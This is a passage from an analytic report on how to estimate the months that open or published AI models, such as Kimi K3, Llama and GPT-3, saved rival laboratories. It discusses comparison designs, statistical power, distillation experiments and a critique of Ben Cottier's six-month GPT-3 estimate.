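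The subtraction also removes any effect the release had on the less exposed group. If the release gave the second laboratory 60 points, it gave the first one 170, or about three months instead of two. If it helped both equally, the estimate would be zero no matter how much it helped.

An analyst could look for an unaffected group by dividing laboratories by language, field or computing budget. However, laboratories too small to run Kimi K3 could still pay for the hosted version or use smaller models that others had distilled from it. A model trained mainly on Chinese and English could also help a laboratory whose product is in Finnish, for example, because skill at coding or mathematics carries over between languages.

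Habibi compared people in different fields. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model on 24 February 2023, and he counted the weekly contributions that about 6,400 researchers who had worked on language models made to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. He compared them with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. He couldn't use other AI researchers because language models were already changing their work too.

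After the release, the language-model researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. Their activity had already been rising faster than the comparison group's before then, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after the release. Habibi adjusted for the earlier trend in several ways. Using only the days before GPT-4's launch, he found a smaller but still substantial increase. He says he can't make strong causal claims and isn't trying to measure the precise effect. His most relevant result for estimating months saved may be that public code changes rose among academics but not noticeably among researchers in industry, where most rivals work. But companies do much of their work in private, and more code doesn't necessarily mean an earlier model.

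Comparing capabilities within one laboratory might work better. If an openly released model is strong only at mathematics, the analyst could compare how a rival's mathematics and biology scores changed. Both depend on the same chips, staff and release schedule, so many other influences cancel out. This assumes that the release didn't help with biology and that the rival didn't respond by moving people from biology to mathematics. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it wouldn't work for a general model like K3, which helps with everything.

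Even a good design of this kind measures only the effect of the newest release. When R1 appeared, laboratories had been using Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for a year or more. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) shows that if a group was already receiving a treatment when observation began, the design measures only how much the effect has changed since then. The analyst also can't check for parallel trends, because nobody observed the group untreated. Both problems apply to estimating how many months all open releases together have saved China.

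### Building a comparison out of several laboratories

If no single laboratory resembles the rival, a weighted mixture of several might, a method called synthetic control. In the invented example below, an equal mixture of laboratories P and Q has the same three scores as the rival before a release, and the analyst uses the mixture's later score to estimate what the rival would have scored without the release.

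| | First score | Second score | Third score | Score after the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 500 | 600 | 700 | 900 |
| Laboratory P | 400 | 550 | 700 | 850 |
| Laboratory Q | 600 | 650 | 700 | 750 |
| Equal mixture of P and Q | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |

The rival ends up 100 points above the mixture, which is a little under two months' lead at 54 points a month. The mixture accounts for the rival having grown faster or slower in the past, which a single comparison laboratory may not do. Habibi used a related method to check his results and got similar figures.

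A mixture of other laboratories that matches the rival's scores before the release is convincing only if those scores cover a long period. With three scores per laboratory and a dozen laboratories to choose from, some mixture will often fit the rival almost perfectly by accident. The usual check is to repeat the calculation as if each comparison laboratory had been the one that got the release, and count how often the gap is as large as the rival's. With nine comparison laboratories, the rival's gap can at best be the largest of ten, which gives a p-value of 0.1. The comparison laboratories could also download the model, so the release may have affected them however well they matched the rival beforehand.

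### Taking access away

A developer can't withdraw published weights, but it can cut off access to a hosted model, and an analyst can study the people who lose it. Italy's government banned ChatGPT over data privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing them. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study software developers, with users in France or Portugal as the comparison group. If Italian developers' work changes when the ban begins and changes back when it ends, few other explanations fit.

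Chinese laboratories have also lost access to some American models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from China, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based. An analyst could compare the progress of Chinese laboratories before and after each date with that of laboratories elsewhere.

This comparison would estimate the value of a hosted model, including the chance to distil it, not of published weights. It would still be useful because it would replace one of the assumed rates in the waiting-time model with a measured one. But neither restriction has ended, so there is no second date to check the estimate against. Some users also got around the restrictions, if Anthropic is right about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some of them date from after September 2025. And Chinese laboratories could switch to open models,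 so a small slowdown might mean that the hosted models had good substitutes.

Jin and colleagues looked for this kind of switch after four American policy events between 2022 and 2024, three of them restrictions on chips and related technology. They counted how often developers copied, or "forked", code projects on GitHub in the five weeks before and after each event. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They also subtracted the gap between the two groups' changes for projects unrelated to language models, to remove anything that affected Chinese developers generally.

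Their method of telling the countries apart is crude. They count a fork as Chinese if it was made in the first 18 hours of the day and as American if it was made later. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, most forks by European and Indian developers count as Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 was also published during the last window, in late December 2024, and may have prompted some of the forks. Still, the result fits the waiting-time model, in which an open release is worth more to a rival that has lost another route. It doesn't show how much more, because forks measure interest in a project, not what anyone achieved with it.

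### How small a saving could anyone detect?

Even if an analyst found a laboratory that the release had not affected, she would still have to separate ordinary variation from the months saved, using only the few models that laboratories publish each year.

Test error is the smaller problem. A difference-in-differences calculation uses four scores, one from before the release and one from after it for each laboratory, so CAISI's margin of ±28 points on a single score grows to ±56, or about one month of progress.

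Individual models also stray from their laboratory's trend, and by much more. A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 passes through about 1,125 points in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI gave that model 999, more than two months of progress below the line. OpenAI's progress may not have followed a straight line, and Anthropic may have been behind OpenAI at the time, but an analyst with one or two models per laboratory can't tell which explanation is right.

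Let σ be the typical distance of a model from its laboratory's trend, d the saving in points, and n the number of models the analyst has from each laboratory on each side of the release. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving at the usual 95 per cent level, she needs

n = (2.8 × 2σ / d)²

The table assumes that σ is 100 points, a little less than Opus 4.6's distance from the line, and that each laboratory publishes three major models a year.

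| Months saved | Saving in points | Models needed from each laboratory, before and again after | Years of data on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 648 | 1 | a third |
| 6 | 324 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 216 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 108 | 27 | 9 |
| 1 | 54 | 108 | 36 |

If test error were the only source of variation, three models on each side of the comparison would be enough to detect a saving of one month. But laboratories publish few models, and their quality varies, so better benchmarks would help only a little.

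Detecting a saving of four months, a typical estimate from the compute model, would take more than two years of data on each side of the release. At the rate in Björkegren's list, developers would publish almost twenty other open models in each of those periods. Adding more laboratories would reduce the years of data needed, but by less than the formula implies, because laboratories that copy each other and buy the same chips tend to speed up and slow down together. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) could find an effect of ChatGPT on the founding of small firms because it compared many small areas of China that differed in their exposure to AI, but there are perhaps a dozen laboratories near the frontier to compare.

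### Experiments with a true control

Researchers can keep the release out of a training run, even if they can't keep it out of a laboratory, because they decide what goes into the run. They train two copies of a model, one with help from a stronger model and one without, and compare the scores.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. One version learned from questions paired with only their answers. Others learned from reasoning traces, the written working that leads to an answer, produced by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

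*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) started with a student model that was already capable, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang trained it on 10,000 responses from Qwen3-14B, a newer model from the same family with twice as many parameters, and tested it on mathematics, programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of ten).

| Student | Test | Untrained student | Questions and answers only | Stronger model's full responses |
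|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K, % | 0.8 | 3.4 | 51.8 to 54.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH, % | 1.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 to 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500, % | 68.4 | – | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HumanEval+, % | 94.5 | – | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.04 | – | 8.20 |

The traces raised Llama's score on GSM8K by about 50 points over bare answers, but on MATH, a harder test, by only 1 to 5 points. The untrained model's scores of around 1 per cent are suspiciously low. Part of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from Llama learning to write out a solution at all, which a laboratory could have taught it without a frontier model.

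Jiang's student gained almost nothing. Its score fell by three problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and by five out of 164 on HumanEval+, and both drops are small enough to be chance. The gain on MT-Bench is weak evidence because the judge was the Qwen model that the student started from. Jiang attributes the result partly to the student and teacher sharing much of their earlier training, so the student may already have learned most of what the teacher could teach it. He tested only one pair of models, and a student with more to learn might have gained more.

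### From a test score to a date

Both experiments are good evidence of what a particular kind of help did to a particular model, with everything else the same. Estimating the months a laboratory saved from these results takes several more steps, and each adds assumptions.

The experiments measure gains in test scores. To convert a gain of 50 points on GSM8K into time saved, the analyst has to know how long the laboratory would have taken to gain those points another way. If it could have asked an open model to write the solutions, that might have taken a day. A gain of five points on MATH might have saved more time if no other model was good enough to write the solutions.

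It would be better to measure the help in compute. Researchers could train several versions of the unaided student with increasing amounts of compute until one matched the student that had help. The ratio of the two amounts is m, the multiplier in the compute model, which converts into months once the rival's rate of growth is known. Neither experiment did this. Even if one had, the multiplier would apply only to the stage of training that the experiment covered. Jiang's whole procedure, including the teacher's responses and all the tests, took about 15 hours on one processor, while a leading laboratory spends months on data, experiments and pre-training. Making one short stage three times as efficient is not equivalent to tripling the compute for the whole project.

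The students were also much smaller than Kimi K3, with three billion and seven billion parameters compared with its 2.8 trillion. The two experiments' results differ by 50 points at nearly the same size, depending on the student and the test, so there's little basis for extending either result to a model several hundred times larger.

The control model is also trained without the substitute that a laboratory lacking the traces would look for, so the difference between the two training runs will usually exaggerate what a resourceful laboratory would have lost.

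A developer could run an experiment with research groups that ask for the weights. It could give the weights to a random half, make the others wait a few months, and record the date each group reached a stated score. The groups without the weights would be free to use substitutes. The developer would have to keep the weights secret during the trial, and groups willing to take part may not resemble the rival that a government worries about.

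Meta came close to creating a comparison group that the release did not touch, though by accident. When it announced the first Llama, it shared the weights only with researchers whose applications it had approved, so for a while some groups that wanted the model had it and others didn't. According to Björkegren, the weights leaked to the public on 3 March 2023, one week after the announcement.

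## By how many months did GPT-3 speed up its rivals?

An analyst who can't find a laboratory unaffected by the release has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. Ben Cottier did this for GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of studies from the end of 2022. He concluded that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by about six months, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 1 and 18. He showed enough of his working for others to redo the estimate, and nobody seems to have worked one out as fully for any later model.

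OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights and training code private and let users query the model through an API. Google and DeepMind still had to train their own models, but they learned that a model this large worked and what many of its settings were. The six-month figure is an estimate of the time that knowledge saved them, so it is little help in estimating how much time an open-weight release would save.

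### How early did GPT-3 come?

Cottier first asked when people, just before GPT-3 appeared, would have expected a model like it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. He extended five trend lines on Epoch AI's chart of training compute for published models until each line reached that amount.

| Trend line | Months after May 2020 when it reaches GPT-3's compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 17 | 0.4 |
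| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, whole deep-learning era | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models | 22 | 0.1 |
| All AI models, recent years only | 75 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 25 months, which would put GPT-3 in June 2022. The 75-month line has only a tenth of the weight but accounts for 7.5 of those months, and without it the average falls to 19. Cottier left that line out when he calculated the spread of the results but kept it in the average.

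An average trend is also a poor guide to when a record will be broken, because the largest models lie above it. Language models with ten times the compute their trend predicted were common, such as Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020. Cottier therefore looked for the date when the main language trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020, only two months after the GPT-3 paper.

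Cottier's remaining evidence was a remark by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have moved, but said it was hard to be sure. Based on this remark, he set the expected date 12 months after the real one.

He gave the average trend a weight of 30 per cent, the trend for record models 50 per cent and the remark 20 per cent:

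0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

GPT-3 therefore came about 11 months early, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months.

### How firm are the eleven months?

The three inputs differ by up to 23 months, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

| Change to the calculation | Months early |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Equal weights | 13 |
| Leave out the average trend | 5 |
| Leave out the record-model trend | 20 |
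| Leave out the researcher's remark | 11 |
| Leave out only the 75-month line | 9 |
| Assume record models use about 3 times the trend's compute instead of 10 | 15 |

Cottier gave half the weight to the record-model trend because it came closer to what he wanted to know, although he thought it less rigorous. His reason is sensible, but someone who trusted the more rigorous calculation could defend an estimate almost double his.

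The two trend estimates also depend on the same trend line. Compute for language models was growing by 0.8 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year, so a tenfold increase took 15 months. Subtracting those 15 months from the main language trend's 17 gives the record-model estimate of 2 months. If the line is in the wrong place because of Epoch AI's data, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. Cottier noted that his interval should probably be wider because the estimates shared data.

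It is possible to work out roughly how much wider. He gave each estimate a margin of about ten months either way. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is

√[(0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²] = 6.2 months

and 10.9 ± 6.2 reproduces his interval of 5 to 17. If the errors in the two trend estimates always move together, the margin grows to 8.2 months and the interval to 3 to 19.

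The ten-month figure is also too small. It is one standard deviation of the trend results, excluding the 75-month one, and on a bell curve one standard deviation either way covers 68 per cent of cases. Covering 90 per cent takes about 1.6. With that correction as well, the interval runs from 3 months late to 24 months early.

Even this treats the estimates as imperfect measurements of one quantity, which is doubtful here. Cottier's interval for the average trend starts in August 2021, after his interval for the record-model trend ends in May 2021. At least one is therefore wrong, yet averaging them produces an interval narrower than either. Averaging the probabilities is safer, and an organiser can do the same with experts' answers. With Cottier's weights and original margins, the middle estimate is then 9 months, and the 90 per cent range runs from 6 months late to 31 months early. The middle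 estimate barely changes, but the range is three times as wide as the one he published.

### From early to sped up

Even if GPT-3 came 11 months early, the time it saved each rival depends on how close that rival already was. Cottier started from the 11 months and adjusted the estimate by judgement. He lowered it to six months partly because leading laboratories had been growing more interested in language models since 2018, which the compute trends didn't fully capture. He widened the range to 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

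His best source on DeepMind was Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the paper on Gopher, DeepMind's first model to surpass GPT-3. Irving told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". GPT-3 therefore sped up work that DeepMind had already started, though Irving didn't say by how much.

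DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it until December 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Using the public dates would give a gap of 18 months instead of seven. If GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished in June 2021, so it did 13 months' work in seven. At the top of Cottier's range, it did 25 months' work in seven, which seems like a large effect for GPT-3 to have had on a project already under way.

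For Google, Cottier relied on the recollections of Iulia Turc, a former software engineer there. She said that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, though perhaps not the inclination, and that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. The essayist Gwern disagrees that it was unsurprising, arguing that AI researchers had no coherent account of why GPT-3 was possible. Even a laboratory that was not surprised by GPT-3 could give its own project more chips after seeing a competitor succeed.

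Meena had already used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which supports Turc's point about resources. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* makes a similar point about DeepMind, which was similar in size to OpenAI and also had the backing of a large technology company. Rethink Priorities says both laboratories lacked insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. According to SemiAnalysis, the Google researcher Noam Shazeer had predicted in an internal memo that language models would come to dominate the world's computing, and key decision-makers mostly ignored it or laughed. If this one account, told years later, is right, Google had the idea but wasn't convinced of it, and a rival's success could provide convincing evidence.

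Cottier used the researcher's remark about "a year earlier" twice, as an estimate of when people expected GPT-3 and as evidence of how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories. The remark directly addresses only the speed-up. It was also the only number on the speed-up that anyone in a position to know had given him, and his final figure is half as large.

Cottier also estimated, with the same range, that another developer would have needed about six months to reach GPT-3's capabilities if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier paper on scaling laws. That earlier paper showed that language models improve predictably with more compute and data. Counted from May 2020, six months means November 2020. But DeepMind, which could read both papers, finished Gopher only in December, so on this reading publication saved nobody any time. Cottier may have meant six months after a rival actually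 reached those capabilities, which would make his two estimates agree. Any such estimate needs to state the date from which it counts.

### Paper, publicity or inside knowledge

Cottier couldn't tell whether the speed-up came from the GPT-3 paper, the excitement that followed it, or knowledge that had reached other labs before the paper. Irving's remark about a push is consistent with any of the three.

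The paper attracted little attention at first. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and published it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their later peak until 11 July 2020. They then rose sharply as early API users posted examples of the model writing software, and peaked in the week of 19 July. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up similar models in the cases Cottier studied, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools. If publicity sped Google up, OpenAI could have reduced that effect considerably by publishing the same paper but withholding the API.

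Some rivals may have known about GPT-3 before its paper appeared in May 2020. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019 and could have published four months sooner than it did. People at two leading laboratories told him that information sometimes passes between peers before publication. Any laboratory that had heard about GPT-3 that winter gained less from the paper. If nothing had leaked, the delay may have held rivals back by up to four months.

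The study's summary listed how long others took to match GPT-3, not how much its release sped them up. One reader wrote to Cottier that a more useful question was "by how much did the release of GPT3 move these projects forward in time?" Cottier replied with the six-month estimate and its range of 1 to 18 months, and said that reasoning about counterfactuals made this figure much harder to estimate.

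### What slowed everyone else down

Most of the developers in Cottier's study were not in Google's position. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text and its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and found 13 such models by September 2022. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Developer | Training finished, estimated | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
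| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | August 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | July 2021 | October 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | September 2021 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

Nobody else announced a GPT-3-like model for a year after the paper. Cottier estimates that such a project takes well under a year, so most of the developers that followed probably started after reading about GPT-3, which is evidence that the paper mattered. Naver also knew about GPT-3, so HyperCLOVA's date doesn't set an upper limit on how long the world would have waited for a similar model without GPT-3.

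Compute held back most of GPT-3's rivals. Cottier estimates that compute made up 87 per cent of the combined cost of compute and salaries, and that these projects needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for it. The next constraint was expertise, especially in training one model across many machines. The cost of the final training run fell from about $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, mainly because Meta could use newer chips. Part of the long wait before anyone matched GPT-3 was therefore a wait for better chips, which publishing the paper did not shorten.

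The study also has estimates for particular materials that a developer might share. They are Cottier's best guesses, with 90 per cent ranges.

| Material | Who benefits | Time saved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it beforehand | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it beforehand | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
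| A large data set, ready to use | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's published settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

Connor Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student, helped found the research collective EleutherAI. It set out to replicate GPT-3 but could get only enough chips to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that used a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Its lead developer estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team would have succeeded with enough chips. Cottier thought this estimate too high but still put the chance above 20 per cent. OpenAI's code would have saved this team about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta, whose engineers could write more of their own code.

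Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's settings saves about 8 per cent of the compute needed to replicate it. In the compute model, that saving is worth 11 days to a rival whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is close to his separate guess of two weeks.

Open training tools helped several of these projects. In 2019, NVIDIA published the code for Megatron-LM, which splits the training of a large model across many chips. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all used it. Cottier expects that it considerably lowered the expertise a team needed to begin, but he didn't estimate how many months this saved. Google and DeepMind had their own software. He is 90 per cent confident that code published a year or more after a model speeds up the leading developers by a month at most.

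### The open copy and the Chinese models

OPT-175B was the first GPT-3-like model whose weights outsiders could obtain, though researchers had to apply for them. When Meta announced it in May 2022, Google and DeepMind already had better models of their own, so it saved them little or no time. Cottier guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM, an open model that followed in July, together sped up work on applying language models by half a month, with a range of zero to two months. He expected no significant effect on the training of stronger models. Many laboratories have since built on Llama and Qwen weights, so his guess may not hold for later releases.

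Cottier first treated OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, as a successful replication of it. He later wrote that he would probably not class it as one if he were starting again. On that view, 23 months is only a minimum for the time it took to replicate GPT-3. The next candidate was GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI announced in August 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. The *GLM-130B* paper reports that the model beat GPT-3 by 5.0 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by 0.9 per cent on MMLU. The developers chose the tests, and the lead on MMLU is small.

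Chinese developers matched GPT-3's size sooner than its abilities. Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α, with about 200 billion parameters, around October 2020, perhaps five months after the GPT-3 paper. But they trained it on some 40 billion tokens, while OpenAI had used 300 billion, and Cottier is 90 per cent confident that PanGu-α was clearly worse than GPT-3. An analyst who compared only parameter counts would have put Huawei only about five months behind OpenAI.

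*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) opens by crediting GPT-3 with showing what scaling up could achieve. Baidu clearly knew the GPT-3 paper, but the acknowledgement doesn't show when Baidu would have trained a model this large without it. Dating when Chinese models matched GPT-3's capability is just as hard. GovAI, a British research centre, surveyed 26 large Chinese models and found that many were trained only on Chinese text and tested only in Chinese, so their scores can't be compared directly with GPT-3's. Cottier's study classes ERNIE 3.0 Titan as GPT-3-like based on its probable compute, yet Tsinghua University reports that GLM-130B outscored it by 24 per cent on a set of Chinese tests. Cottier doesn't estimate how much GPT-3 sped up Chinese developers.

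### Rules for combining estimates

The figures in an average should all estimate the same quantity, but the compute trends give the date when people expected GPT-3, while the researcher's remark gives a speed-up. It would have been cleaner to estimate the expected date from the trends alone, which gives 10.6 months, and to keep the researcher's 12 months as a separate estimate of the speed-up, so that each piece of evidence counted once.

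Estimates that share data should count as one. If the remaining estimates are independent measurements with random errors, averaging them rightly narrows the range. If they rest on rival assumptions, only one of which can be right, the analyst should average their probabilities instead, so that the combined range covers both. Intervals that don't overlap, like Cottier's two for the compute trends, suggest rival assumptions.

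Some methods, such as using the date of another developer's equivalent release, give only an upper limit on the months saved. That limit should cap the estimate but not be averaged into it. It is valid only if the other developer's plans didn't depend on the release being studied. HyperCLOVA doesn't meet this condition, so it sets no limit for GPT-3.

A single best guess leaves out too much when the range is lopsided. If the probabilities are spread evenly between the points of Cottier's estimate (1, 6 and 18 months), there is a 23 per cent chance that GPT-3 saved its rivals less than three months and a 28 per cent chance that it saved them more than a year. The average saving is about 8 months, and a government comparing the average time rivals save under several publication policies should use that figure instead of 6. The analyst should also publish the result with each input left out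 in turn, as in the table above, so that readers can see which judgement they would have to dispute to change the result.

Cottier's estimate can also be restated as training compute, which an insider could check. Compute for language models was growing 6.3-fold a year, so a six-month speed-up amounts to a 2.5-fold increase in compute. Gopher took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate implies that, without GPT-3, DeepMind would have used about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP on its largest language model in December 2020. Cottier's range implies between 0.4 × 10²³ and 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's budget plans from early 2020 could narrow that range considerably, but Cottier had no access to them.
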